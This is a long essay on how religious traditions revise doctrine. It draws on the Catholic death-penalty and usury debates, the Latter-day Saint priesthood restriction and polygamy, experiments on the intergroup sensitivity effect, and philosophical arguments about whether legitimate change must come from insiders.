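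Two weeks after the revision appeared, 45 Catholic scholars and clergy published an appeal in *First Things* asking the cardinals to urge Francis to withdraw it. They argued that scripture and the constant teaching of the church allow the state to execute murderers, citing a verse in Genesis on shedding the blood of those who shed blood. The philosopher Edward Feser, one of the most persistent critics, objects to the word "inadmissible". He argues that if it means execution is wrong in itself, the church has reversed its teaching. If it means only that execution is wrong in present conditions, he argues, the pope has made a practical judgement about prisons and crime, and Catholics may respectfully disagree with it.

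Feser's dilemma is hard to escape because Francis's reasons support different conclusions. Better prisons are a change of circumstances, which Benedict XVI's account easily covers. But a murderer in the thirteenth century had as much dignity as one today, so if execution attacks that dignity, it always did. The Vatican has since leaned towards this stronger claim, although Ladaria's defence had depended on circumstances. In *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration on human dignity, the doctrinal office said that the death penalty violates every person's dignity regardless of the circumstances.

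In 1999, Kaveny thought capital punishment was a harder case than usury or slavery, because the church had once taught that executing the guilty was good for society, and John Paul II was replacing that teaching with the view that executions were harmful.

Leo XIV has kept to the official account, citing the death penalty as one example when he told the International Theological Commission that the church's understanding grows without a break in its teaching. In September 2025 he told reporters that someone who opposes abortion but supports the death penalty is not really pro-life, but added that he did not know whether anyone had all the truth on such questions. His support makes it harder for critics to treat the revision as peculiar to Francis, but it does not answer Feser's objection.

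### Could any of these theories have ruled a change out?

People who used these theories before a change often reached conclusions that the church later rejected. Conservative bishops in the 1960s said the text on the Jews contradicted what the church had always taught. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre said the same of religious freedom, and Dulles remarks that Lefebvre and Noonan read the council in curiously similar ways.

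Newman faced such a question in 1863, when a fellow Catholic asked him to comment on a planned lecture that would call slavery intrinsically evil. According to Dulles, Newman wanted slavery to end but would not call it intrinsically evil, because Paul would then have had to order the slaveholder Philemon to free all his slaves at once. If Noonan is right about John Paul II, Newman, who wrote the seven notes, failed to foresee one of the clearest changes in Catholic moral teaching.

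Once a teaching has changed, theologians can always separate its principle from its application, but they rarely agree on the distinction beforehand. Kaveny shows how flexible their methods are. In 1913 the Jesuit Arthur Vermeersch argued that Benedict XIV's letter on usury was not infallible because he had addressed it only to the bishops of Italy, and that the Holy Office could not make it infallible by extending it to the whole church. Catholics who want to change the ban on contraception read papal documents in the same way. Kaveny concludes that anyone who accepts the change on usury but opposes one on contraception needs an argument about sex and marriage, because the status of the documents does not settle the question.

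The stricter theories are also circular. *Christian Moral Principles*, by the theologian Germain Grisez, reasonably states that simply contradicting an earlier teaching would not develop it. But a Catholic who is certain that the church can't contradict itself will then conclude that every change it has accepted was a development. By that reasoning, no accepted change could count as a reversal, so no one can use the theory to decide which changes to refuse.

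The Catholic Church cannot withdraw a dogma it has solemnly defined, such as the resurrection of Jesus. This limit depends on how much authority stands behind a teaching. A Dominican journal's review of Noonan's book, *A Church That Can and Cannot Change by John T. Noonan Jr* (2006), therefore calls for more work on such levels of authority. Such levels might have ruled out some changes in advance, but the ban on usury did not last even though a council had threatened to punish its opponents as heretics. Latter-day Saints have no comparable list of teachings that a president could not revise by revelation. Their safeguard is that a president needs the agreement of his fellow leaders.

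Noonan's emphasis on experience gives some idea of where change may come next. In 1999 he wrote that the death penalty was "on the brink of moral condemnation", which was a good guess, though John Paul II had already gone most of the way to condemning it. He later suggested that future Christians may condemn, among other things, prisons, eating animals, and cars, which kill a million people a year. If he is right about prisons, the church would have to condemn one of the alternatives to execution it now relies on.

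Experience can also mislead. Kaveny, writing in Commonweal in 2006, points out that the church was persecuted at first, but that theologians as eminent as Augustine and Aquinas later helped to justify force against heretics. For many centuries, educated Catholics would have seen this as progress in understanding. She asks how anyone can tell a development from a mistake while it is happening, and does not claim to know.

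## Do believers accept a change more readily when it comes from an insider?

Few Catholics have read Newman's notes or Dulles's reply to Noonan. Most hear about a changed teaching from a priest, a relative or the news, so their reaction may depend less on how well the change fits earlier teaching than on who tells them. Experiments suggest that people are more receptive to insiders, but most of the evidence concerns criticism of nations and other secular groups rather than changes in religious doctrine. Being more receptive also does not always lead people to act differently.

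### The same criticism from a different speaker

Psychologists call the insider's advantage the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) first described it in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*. They asked Australians to read a script in which a speaker, identified as either Australian or foreign, praised or criticised Australia. Readers took criticism from a fellow Australian surprisingly well, but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. They found the same pattern when university students read criticism of students. In a further experiment, they traced the difference to readers judging the insider's criticism to be more legitimate and more constructive.

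The gap between reactions to insiders and outsiders can be large. *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (University of Queensland, 2004) describes the results of three more experiments, which Hornsey and Imani reported in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (2004). Australians read an interview in which the speaker called them intolerant of Asians, racist towards Aboriginal people and uncultured. Most agreed when they thought the speaker was Australian, and only 5% strongly disagreed, compared with half when they thought the speaker was English.

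Australians were as defensive toward foreign critics who had lived in Australia for several years as toward those who had never been there. Hornsey concluded that people reject outside critics because they distrust the critics' motives, and that showing expertise does not remove this distrust. If the same is true of religion, Jules Isaac's knowledge of the Gospels and the catechism of Trent would have done little to win over Catholics who doubted his intentions.

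The intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people take criticism better from insiders than from outsiders, probably applies to religion to some extent. *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016) lists religion among the identities for which researchers have found the effect, along with nationality, university and field of study.

The effect has also held up in larger tests. Thürmer and McCrea (2025), in *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism*, describe an experiment with 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four harsh comments, two about their own nation and two about another. In each pair, one comment supposedly came from a member of the criticised nation and the other from a foreigner. In all three countries, people rejected the same criticism of their own nation more strongly when it came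 from a foreigner than when it came from a compatriot.

Earlier studies reportedly found that people typically rated a comment 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations more favourably when it came from an insider than when it came from an outsider. At a difference of 0.8, about four in five people who heard from an insider would rate the comment more favourably than the average person who heard from an outsider.

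However, the comments were insults. One called its targets "dim-witted", and the insider's version differed from the outsider's mainly in saying "we" instead of "they". A foreigner who calls a whole nation stupid gives readers good reason to suspect malice. An outsider who argued with reasons and in a respectful tone might do better, but this experiment did not test this.

### Bystanders object too

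Defending one's own group does not seem to fully explain why people respond more harshly to outside critics. Thürmer and McCrea (2021) tested this explanation in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*. They thought most early studies had been too small and had relied on opinions that participants could give without sacrificing anything. In a larger, preregistered experiment, they varied whether the critic belonged to the criticised group and whether that group was the participant's own. They expected only people strongly attached to a group to give something up to punish an outside critic. Instead, the effect was even larger among bystanders, who had no connection with the criticised group, and it appeared in participants' actions as well as their statements.

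Participants seem to have been applying a rule of manners that people should criticise only their own group. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, found something similar during the European refugee crisis. They asked 808 ethnic Dutch people about a man in Gouda who had put up a poster that read either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". They named him Johan Kok in some versions and Yusuf Hamdi in others.

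On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed more with a man who blamed his own side (3.48) than with one who blamed the other (2.94). They also agreed more with Johan Kok when he blamed the Dutch (3.75) than when he blamed refugees (2.96), so they were not simply favouring their own group. The overall gap was about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than in the earlier experiments.

The rule against outside criticism is not universal. In Thürmer and McCrea's later experiment, Canadians and Japanese objected to outside criticism of other nations, but Chinese participants did not.

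Religious people sometimes say openly that outsiders should not argue over a faith's doctrine, as Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik did when he advised Jews not to debate the Catholic Church's theology. A believer who follows this rule can dismiss an outsider's argument without asking whether it is true. It would also be hard for the outsider to gain a hearing through goodwill alone, because the believer objects to the outsider speaking at all.

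### How insiders lose their advantage

Being an insider does not guarantee that a critic will be well received. Tan reports that the insider's advantage disappears when the critic is new to the group or seems weakly attached to it. Insiders also meet more resistance if they speak in public or while their group is in conflict with another. Tarrant and Campbell found in *Responses to within‐group criticism* that people judge insider critics more harshly if they have broken the group's norms before.

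Several of the reformers in the Catholic and Latter-day Saint cases had at least one of these handicaps. John Oesterreicher was a convert, and Lowry Nelson published his criticism in a secular magazine. Hugh Brown spoke to a newspaper while protests against the church were still going on, so both the public audience and the conflict counted against him.

Spencer Kimball had upheld the restriction in public and sought the apostles' agreement in private. This probably made him a more persuasive reformer than Brown, although he also had the advantage of being the church's president.

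Members may not agree on who is an insider. Adelman and Verkuyten told participants that Yusuf Hamdi was born and raised in the Netherlands and worked there, but the participants still treated his criticism of the Dutch as an outsider's.

Outsiders can sometimes reduce their disadvantage. Tan describes experiments in which outside critics met less defensiveness if they said "we" to appeal to a wider shared identity, or admitted that their own group had similar problems. Such admissions do not always help. Ireland, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *They Have a Point*, tested them among American racial groups, and also tested whether outsiders do better if they praise a group before criticising it. In 2023 some of the same team, led by Katherine White, had shown that outsiders face this disadvantage among such groups, and that European Americans responded more warmly to praise from another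 race than from their own.

In the newer study, 827 students, mostly about 20 years old, read an interview that criticised their racial group. One criticism of European Americans was that they have a serious problem with drug abuse. The speaker was a member of the group, an outsider, an outsider who also criticised his own group, or an outsider who began with praise. The table shows how favourably students rated the comments, from 1 to 7.

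| Students | Insider | Outsider | Outsider who also criticised his own group | Outsider who began with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 3.88 | 2.40 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| European American | 4.16 | 3.67 | 3.56 | 4.36 |
| Latino American | 3.83 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 3.61 |

The outsider's disadvantage was much smaller among European Americans than among the other two groups. Members of minorities may have more reason to suspect outsiders' motives. However, the researchers recruited fewer African American participants than they had aimed for and advise caution about the results for that group.

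The outsider gained very little by criticising his own group. Praise helped more, and the researchers conclude that it reduces the insider's advantage among European and Latino Americans but not among African Americans, whose ratings of the outsider rose but stayed well below their ratings of the insider. *Nostra Aetate*, which Pope Paul VI issued with his bishops, similarly begins its treatment of other religions with what Catholics can admire in them.

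### A better hearing and a change of conduct

Ireland and colleagues also asked students how willing they were to do something about the problem, such as volunteering for a drug abuse charity. The critic's race did not significantly affect their willingness, although it strongly affected how they rated the comments. People can apparently resent a critic and still be as willing to act on the criticism as if they liked him.

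Outsiders may even be more persuasive than insiders, but the evidence is mixed. *Who says we are bad people* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism, especially when doing nothing might make others think badly of them. Ireland and colleagues cite a later study by Rabinovich and Morton, in which outside critics strengthened people's intentions to act on the environment more than insiders did. Ireland and colleagues did not find the same result in their own experiment.

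Other experiments show that criticism from outsiders can make people defensive. In five experiments reported in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre found that people put arguing with an outside critic ahead of finishing their own work, even when they were paid to finish it. In a summary of ten experiments, Thürmer and McCrea add that people will also pay to punish such a critic. The tendency to argue back disappeared when participants could first affirm their group's worth in another way.

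Much of this evidence on behaviour comes from the same small team. *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) reported the punishment effect, and a public register of replications lists only one for that paper, by the same two researchers. The effect was also modest, at about 0.27 standard deviations.

Both reactions seem plausible in the Latter-day Saint case. Church leaders reaffirmed the restriction when protests were at their height, as people preoccupied with answering critics might. But they also worried about how the church looked to outsiders, and we can't run an experiment to find out which concern mattered more to them.

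Criticism aimed at a person rather than the group can hurt more when it comes from an insider. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes earlier research in which participants received mostly negative feedback from their own group and from another. The feedback from their own group upset them more and made them more defensive, perhaps because they cared more about what that group thought of them. Similarly, a Catholic who supports the death penalty might take it harder if Pope Leo XIV told him he was not really pro-life than if a secular campaigner did.

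### A verse or a scientific study

When a religious authority uses the tradition's own reasoning to argue for a change, either the argument or the speaker's standing as an insider may persuade believers. The distinction matters because an outsider can make the same argument. An experiment in Egypt offers some evidence on the effect of the argument.

In 2013 the political scientists Tarek Masoud, Amaney Jamal and Elizabeth Nugent surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,492 Egyptian adults. One group read a short argument for women's political leadership that interpreted a verse of the Qur'an, and another read one that referred to scientific studies. Two more groups read the corresponding arguments against women's leadership, and a fifth group read nothing. The researchers then asked whether people's view of a woman as president or prime minister was closer to positive or negative.

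An argument from the Qur'an persuaded more people to accept women's leadership than a scientific argument did, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Using the Qur'an to Empower Arab Women*. People who read the Qur'anic argument were 24% more likely to accept women's leadership than those who read nothing, and 18% more likely than those who read the scientific argument. These are relative figures. For example, if 40 in 100 people accepted women's leadership without reading an argument, about 50 would after reading the Qur'anic one.

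The Qur'anic argument had the most effect on men, on people with no formal education and on the less religious, though even the less religious were moderately religious and mostly prayed every day. The effect on men was largest when a woman interviewed them. More religious people responded more to the scientific argument. They may already have had a settled idea, learned from their own teachers, of what the Qur'an says on the subject, which a few lines in a survey could not change.

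People may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they disagree with the Qur'an. The researchers anticipated this and asked a parallel question about a limit on wages, with its own religious and secular arguments, because they expected culture and religion to influence views on it less. But even if people answered sincerely, they did so moments after reading the argument, and none of them had to vote for a woman.

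In one experiment, an argument from the Qur'an persuaded more Egyptians than a secular one did, which supports part of David Beetham's idea that legitimacy depends on people's own beliefs. But the argument worked even though it came from a survey rather than a mufti, so its source may not have needed much religious standing.

Scriptural arguments may have less effect when the text seems explicit. The Qur'an does not directly address whether a woman may be prime minister, but it does give a daughter half a son's share of an inheritance. In *Attitudes towards Islamic Inheritance*, Rabie and El-Bialy (2025) asked 231 Egyptian Muslims about two fathers who avoided inheritance law by giving their property away while they were alive. One gave everything to his three daughters. The other gave his son and daughter equal shares because he believed in gender equality.

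About half the participants (51%) disapproved of both fathers. More religious participants were more likely to do so, while those with stronger beliefs in male privilege tended to approve of the gift to the three daughters and reject the equal division.

The study did not test any argument for changing the rule, so it is not evidence that a scholar would fail to persuade the participants. The father's stated reason was also secular. Most participants were university graduates who had passed the survey on to friends and family, so they may not be typical of Egyptians. Still, the result fits the usual limit on ijtihad, which leaves jurists little room where they regard a text as certain.

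### A scholar's approval in Lahore

An experiment in Pakistan came closer to how a religious authority would communicate a change. In *Female labor force participation and religiosity in the patriarchal urban Pakistan*, Makino and Umer (2025) studied 507 households in Lahore. Each had an unmarried, college-educated daughter or sister who was not working, and a father or elder brother who made the main decisions.

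Interviewers read one of two messages to the men in 341 of the households. One message presented evidence that Islam allows women to work, and the other listed rules for women who do, such as having a guardian's permission and following Islamic dress. An Islamic scholar had checked and adjusted both, and the interviewers told the men he had approved them. The remaining 166 men heard no message.

The men rated work outside the home 0 if they thought it was a bad idea, 1 if they approved only of white-collar jobs, and 2 if they approved generally. Men who heard no message averaged 1.18 for women in general and 1.03 for their own daughters and sisters. Men who heard the encouraging message scored about 0.19 higher for women in general and 0.27 higher for their daughters and sisters. The second increase is notable because men in such societies often support women's work in principle but not for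 their own families. The message about the rules had no clear effect.

The researchers returned about six months later. The men still scored about 0.20 higher on attitudes to their own daughters or sisters, but the difference was statistically weak and was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Their views of women's work in general had returned to those of the comparison group. The share of young women who wanted to work after finishing their education was 14 percentage points higher than the 46% in households that heard nothing. The interviewers had not read the message to these women, who had presumably picked up a change at home.

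Politeness might explain some of the men's answers, since they probably guessed what the interviewers hoped to hear. Right after the message, the researchers gave them 1,000 rupees and invited them to donate any part of it to an organisation that helps women earn a living. Men who had heard the encouraging message gave no more than the others. Politeness is less likely to explain the young women's ambitions, but only three women in the whole sample had paid work by the end, too few to test whether the message changed what families did.

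The sample has limits. The researchers could not afford to choose households at random, so they relied on referrals from one family to the next. Half of those they approached refused, and 14% dropped out. Families who had already paid for a daughter's college education were also probably more open to the message than most.

Makino and Umer compared a message that a scholar had approved with no message, so their study can't show whether the scholar's approval made a difference. They did not test a secular argument, as the Egyptian researchers did, or the same religious argument without the scholar's approval. Separating the effect of the speaker from that of the scripture would take at least four groups, in which a cleric and an ordinary person each make a request with a verse and without one. The cleric's standing would explain the effect if he were equally persuasive without the verse, and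 the scripture would explain it if an ordinary person citing the verse were as persuasive as the cleric.

### Persuading the clergy

An outsider can also try to persuade insiders, who will then speak to everyone else. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pakistan's government required religious leaders to tell their congregations to wear masks at prayers. *Religious Leaders' Compliance with State Authority* (Vyborny, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which community religious leaders were 25% more likely to comply if they had a one-to-one conversation encouraging them to.

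Adding religious content to the conversations made no difference, perhaps because the leaders had their own religious knowledge and did not need an outsider to supply more. The leaders who responded were mainly those who already understood how the disease spread, so the conversations seem to have prompted them to act on what they knew rather than changed their minds.

Wearing a mask is a policy, not a doctrine, so a cleric can recommend it without admitting that his predecessors were wrong. But the trial resembles one part of the Catholic case. Jules Isaac presented his argument to John XXIII in private, and Catholics then made it to the bishops. The intergroup sensitivity effect suggests that this was a better plan than a public campaign, because people who might have resisted the argument from Isaac, an outsider, heard it from a cardinal.

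### One message on one day

These experiments measure reactions over a few minutes, or at most a few months. The Catholic Church took more than five years after Isaac's audience to hold a vote, and centuries to permit interest. Repetition might strengthen the weak effect of a single message, especially if children hear the new teaching at school. It might also do nothing, since the men in Lahore had largely lost their more favorable view of women's work in general within months.

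The experiments also presented people with one argument at a time, whereas believers in a real dispute hear from insiders on both sides. Catholics in 1965 could listen to Bea or to Lefebvre, and Egyptians with savings could follow Tantawi or the scholars who rejected his fatwa. When insiders disagree, a believer cannot choose between them by membership alone, and may go by rank or learning, or pick the view that suits him better.

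None of the experiments involved a pope or a church president, whom members believe they have a duty to follow. Besides arguing for a change, such leaders can rewrite prayers, change what seminaries teach and remove clergy who object, so the next generation may never hear the old teaching presented as true. An old belief may therefore decline more because insiders control the institutions than because members trust insiders more.

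Members can apparently accept a new rule from their leaders while keeping much of what they believed about the old one. Most of the American Latter-day Saints surveyed in 2016 still thought the restriction on Black members had been God's will, though their leaders had never told them otherwise.

Surveys of members also miss people who have left. If those who most dislike a change leave the church, support for it among the remaining members will rise even if nobody has changed their mind. Surveys will likewise understate opposition to an old rule if the people it offended have already left. An experimenter can avoid this problem by tracking everyone who took part, including dropouts, but historians of a church rarely have a list of everyone they would need to track. They also can't observe how Catholics would have reacted if the same text on the Jews had come from the World Council of Churches.

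## Is a change legitimate only if it comes from inside?

Experiments can show that people listen to insiders more readily than to outsiders, but not that they ought to. A congregation might follow its own leaders into a worse teaching, or reject a better one because an outsider proposed it. Rightful legitimacy depends on whether the people entitled to make a change made it for good reasons and in a proper way. Several philosophers have argued that this requires something to come from inside, but they do not always make clear whether they mean the reasons or the decision. The reasons can come from outside even when the decision is made inside. For example, Jules Isaac, a Jewish historian, supplied reasons for a change that Catholic bishops later voted on.

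### The connected critic

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known case for insiders in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985). He thinks that in most moral arguments, people interpret values they already hold. He contrasts this with discovering moral truths, like a prophet who brings commandments down from a mountain, and with inventing a morality from scratch by some fair procedure.

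Critics can work with existing values because rulers have to justify themselves to everyone else, and so proclaim ideals they fail to live up to. The French revolutionaries promised equality but mostly meant equality before the law, and later radicals took the promise literally and asked for more.

Walzer's model is the connected critic, who argues with his neighbours from principles they share and wants their common life to succeed. He needs some distance from people in power but very little from his community, and Walzer writes that the distance "is measured in inches". Walzer rejects the idea that a critic must be detached. He compares the detached critic to an imperial judge in a colony, who wishes the natives well and applies principles he learned in Paris or Oxford.

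His main example is the prophet Amos. In the eighth century BCE, Amos attacked Israelite merchants who strictly kept the Sabbath but were impatient for it to end so they could go back to cheating the poor. He reminded them that God had freed their ancestors from slavery in Egypt, so by oppressing the poor they were committing the Egyptians' crime. Jonah, by contrast, could only announce the doom of the foreign city of Nineveh, because he knew nothing of its history or ideals that he could appeal to.

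The comparison partly favours Jonah. In the biblical story, the people of Nineveh repent at once, whereas Amos was apparently forced to leave the shrine at Bethel. Jonah may have succeeded partly because he warned that God would destroy the city in forty days, which is more a threat than an argument.

Walzer's other reason for preferring insiders is that disconnected critics tend to end up using force. Lenin and his colleagues brought back from the West a theory with no Russian roots, and once in power they had to compel people to live by it. The rival Social Revolutionaries based their case on the values of the Russian village. Walzer suspects that their account of the old village commune was largely fanciful, but says that peasants recognised the values in it.

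This warning is reasonable, but it rests on a few examples, and insiders use force too. The bishops at Vienne threatened to punish fellow Catholics as heretics for defending usury. Walzer also allows an outsider to become a critic by entering imaginatively into a community's practices. By that standard, Isaac counted as an insider when he quoted the catechism of Trent to John XXIII, although he was never a Catholic.

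### Traditions that repair themselves

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave insiders a larger role. His 1988 book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* follows moral argument through classical Athens, papal Rome and Presbyterian Edinburgh. He argues that everyone learns what counts as a good reason from some tradition. According to *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith*, a tradition progresses when its members solve its problems by its own standards. If they cannot, it falls into what MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis.

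MacIntyre thinks members can end such a crisis with new ideas that solve the problem, explain why the old ideas could not, and remain continuous with the tradition's central beliefs. The Latter-day Saint revelation of 1978 solved the problem and arguably preserved that continuity. But church leaders deliberately avoided explaining why the old ideas had failed, and many members still believe that God wanted the restriction. The Catholic bishops who rejected the deicide charge in 1965 also said nothing about how their church had come to teach it.

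In MacIntyre's account, insiders judge new ideas but do not have to originate them. He admires Aquinas for renewing Christian theology with the help of Aristotle, a pagan whose works reached Paris partly through Muslim and Jewish scholars. He also accepts that members of a tradition may find that a rival tradition explains its failure better than they can, and may rationally join it.

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born law professor at Emory University, has the more practical aim of getting Muslims to accept human rights that conflict with parts of classical Islamic law. *Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights* (Baderin, 2010) quotes his view that such principles work only with "sufficient cultural and religious legitimacy", and that providing it requires an Islamic discourse. The biographical note to An-Na'im (2010), a set of lectures at Berkeley, describes projects on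 reform "through internal cultural transformation".

An-Na'im also wants dialogue between cultures, though he expects more from conversations among Muslims. In remarks on the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, reported in The Chautauquan Daily, he called such exchanges "a two-way street". An American who asks Muslims to reconsider their law should expect questions about American law in return.

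His argument is mainly about what will work, so it concerns accepted legitimacy. It gives outsiders a good reason to let Muslims lead, but it does not show that a reform led by outsiders would be wrong.

### Governing themselves

According to the argument from self-government, a change in doctrine is legitimate only if it comes from inside. Members live by a church's teachings, pay for its buildings and bring up their children in it, so they should decide what it teaches. An outsider who imposed a better doctrine would still be making a decision that belonged to the members, just as a foreign parliament would if it passed a good law for a neighbouring country. The argument doesn't depend on insiders being wiser than outsiders.

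The argument fits some churches badly. Catholic bishops regard themselves as stewards of a faith they received, and ordinary Catholics do not elect them. In such a church, "self-government" means that outsiders should not override the church's rules, including those that give most members no vote.

John Stuart Mill defended a strong form of the principle in *On Liberty* (1859), using the Latter-day Saints as his example. He thought polygamy violated the liberty of the women in it. But the Latter-day Saints had moved to a remote desert, and Mill could not see what right other people had to stop them living as they liked there. He was not aware that any community had "a right to force another to be civilised". His argument applied only if dissatisfied members were free to leave, the community did not attack others, and the people who suffered did not ask outsiders for help. He opposed the use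 of force but had no objection to missionaries going there to preach against polygamy.

### Does it matter who thought of the argument?

One objection to the insiders' case is that a reason is no worse for coming from an outsider. If the deicide charge contradicted the catechism of Trent, it did so before any Catholic noticed and regardless of Isaac's religion. A Catholic who dismissed his dossier because he was Jewish would have made an elementary mistake in logic.

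A defender of insiders can reply that outsiders often misunderstand what they criticise. MacIntyre says that understanding another tradition means learning it like a second first language, and few outsiders do this. But this reply makes understanding the test rather than membership, and some outsiders would pass that test while many members would fail it.

A better reply is that most believers cannot check a claim about Hebrew grammar or a nineteenth-century archive, so they reasonably want to know who is making it and whether that person wishes them well. This justifies caution until someone they trust has confirmed the claim, but not rejecting it after that. The objection therefore succeeds against any rule that the reasons for a change must come from inside, but it doesn't address who should decide.

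### The people a teaching harms

Self-government covers what a community does to itself, but some doctrines harm people outside it. Jews had no vote when the Second Vatican Council revised Catholic teaching about them in 1965, and Rabbi Abraham Heschel could only ask bishops and a pope to listen to him. The Latter-day Saint restriction on Black members also affected Nigerians who wanted to join the church but had no way to be baptised.

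Walzer answers that everyone may appeal to a minimal code, consisting mainly of rules against violence. Amos condemns Israel's neighbours for breaking treaties and driving whole peoples into exile, although they never shared Israel's covenant with God. On this view, Jews were entitled to demand that Catholics stop attacking and degrading them, whatever Catholics believed about the crucifixion. Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik held nearly the same position, as he thought Jews should ask the church to condemn antisemitism but should not debate its theology.

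The line is hard to draw when the belief itself does the harm. A sermon that calls a congregation's neighbours Christ-killers both states a doctrine and encourages hatred of them. Outsiders surely have a right to protest such a doctrine by name and to expect an answer. It is less clear that they have a right to choose its replacement, and the Jewish organisations at the council did not generally claim that right.

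Insiders who cannot speak up are a harder problem. Walzer points out that an oppressed person who sees through his own eyes is as much a critic as any intellectual, but such a person needs to be able to speak. Mill would wait for sufferers to ask for help, but young children can neither ask nor leave. Mill also explains that women accepted polygamy because custom taught them to think marriage "the one thing needful". If custom can teach people to accept their situation, their silence is poor evidence that they are content with it.

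A critic in a small, beleaguered community, such as the Amish or Hasidic Jews, may find little in its own tradition to appeal to. Walzer suggests that the critic appeal to the wider tradition the community belongs to, such as Protestantism or Judaism, or to American liberalism. This helps where the wider tradition is more favorable to the critic's case, but appealing to liberalism is close to criticizing from outside.

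Outsiders who intervene for the voiceless have a poor record too. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that Spain could lawfully protect the victims of human sacrifice in Central America, since most of them, including children, died against their will. Walzer thinks that the Spaniards may have been right to oppose the practice, but that their criticism mostly served to justify conquest.

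An-Na'im's method can leave people at risk while they wait for it to work. In a 1992 essay on cruel punishment, he concluded that debate among Muslims could restrict the Qur'anic penalty of amputation for theft in practice, but was unlikely to abolish it in principle, because believers take it as God's command. Someone facing that penalty might reasonably prefer whichever argument stops it soonest, whether it comes from inside or outside the tradition.

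### Who gets called an outsider

The insider rule also assumes that people can agree on who is inside. But critics often belong to the community in every ordinary sense, and their opponents deny that they belong because of what the critics say.

In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), the Indian-born philosopher Uma Narayan answers the charge that feminists in countries like India are "Westernised" and have turned against their own culture. As Oberlin College's *Issues of Multicultural and Global Feminism* explains, she denies that their ideals have to come from the West. She traces her own feminism to childhood memories of her mother's unhappiness in her husband's family home. She also notes that men who have taken up Western clothes and machines make the charge selectively, calling a change Western when it benefits women. The charge is especially odd in her case, since Hussain (2000) places her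 book in postcolonial feminism, a field known for criticising Western imperialism.

Religious authorities can go further than calling a critic foreign and declare that he no longer belongs to the tradition. An-Na'im's teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, was clearly a connected critic, since he argued for reform of Islamic law from the Qur'an itself. A Sudanese court ruled that he was no longer a Muslim, and the government hanged him as an apostate in 1985.

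Walzer could reply that no authority certifies who is a member. A connected critic "earns his authority, or fails to do so, by arguing with his fellows". Walzer quotes André Brink, an Afrikaner writer who opposed apartheid. Other Afrikaners treated Brink as a traitor, but he thought he was defending the best of their heritage. Amos was also treated as an outsider when the priest Amaziah told him to go back to the southern kingdom of Judah, where he came from, and prophesy there.

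This reply is attractive, but it weakens the rule. If critics become insiders when enough members accept their arguments, nobody can use the rule to decide beforehand whom to listen to. The reply also substitutes accepted legitimacy for rightful legitimacy, because an unpopular reformer would count as an outsider until enough members agreed with him.

### Brigham Young was an insider

A change is not good just because it comes from inside a tradition. Brigham Young was president of the LDS Church and spoke as its prophet when he announced in 1852 that Black men could not hold the priesthood. Joseph Smith had known that Elijah Abel, a Black man, held it, so Young departed from earlier practice at least as clearly as Spencer Kimball did when he ended the restriction in 1978. If an insider's decision were enough, both changes would be equally legitimate.

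Hardly anyone claims that coming from inside is enough to make a change legitimate. Defenders of insiders usually also require good reasons and a proper procedure. They can say that Young's change failed on both counts. He relied on the curse of Cain, which the Bible never connects with the priesthood. The church now acknowledges that it has no documented revelation behind the rule, though its leaders required a revelation before they would end it. Defenders can add that some of the church's own teachers noticed these weaknesses, and MacIntyre expects a tradition to work on internal problems of this sort.

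The tradition did correct itself, but it took 126 years, and many of the people the restriction excluded died before it ended. One was Elijah Abel, whom church leaders refused the full temple rites until his death in 1884. Outsiders who called the rule unjust in the 1960s were right, and the leaders with the authority to change it were wrong.

### The 1890 manifesto

A decision can also come from inside a tradition without being free. The clearest example is the Latter-day Saints' decision to stop polygamy, which they called plural marriage. Oman (2023), a law review essay, calls it a dramatic example of how law changes religion.

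The practice was itself an inside change. According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Official Declaration 1*, monogamy is God's standard for marriage unless he declares otherwise, and members began plural marriage in the early 1840s after a revelation to Joseph Smith. Church leaders announced it publicly in 1852. The church's student manual, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Official Declaration 1, Manifesto* (2002), describes how the federal government responded:

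- In 1862 Congress made polygamy in the territories punishable by a $500 fine and five years in prison.
- In 1879 the Supreme Court upheld that law in a test case that the church had helped to arrange. The judges held that religious freedom did not protect criminal acts.
- In 1882 Congress took the vote and public office from people who practised polygamy.
- In 1887 it dissolved the church as a legal corporation, directed its property to Utah's schools and took the vote from all the territory's women.

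The last measure is hard to reconcile with any claim that the law was meant to rescue women from polygamy. These women had been voting since 1870, and the law took away their most effective way of saying what they wanted.

John Taylor, the church's president, died in hiding in July 1887. That November a court appointed a receiver to take over the church's property. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1890) records a petition by members who valued the property held by the receiver at about $750,000, not counting the Salt Lake City block where the temple stood. The property included 30,158 sheep and $237,666.15 in cash.

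The historian Lyman recounts in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)* that early in 1890 the Court upheld an Idaho law denying the vote to church members who merely believed in plural marriage. Members of Congress then took up a bill to extend the voting ban to Latter-day Saints generally. On 19 May the Court upheld the 1887 law by six votes to three. Justice Joseph Bradley called a community organised to practise polygamy "in a measure, a return to barbarism", and compared its plea of religious belief to one that Indian assassins might make for murder. Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented, saying in a passage quoted in Citizendium's *Mormon Church v. United States* that Congress could make polygamy a crime but could not use that power to confiscate property.

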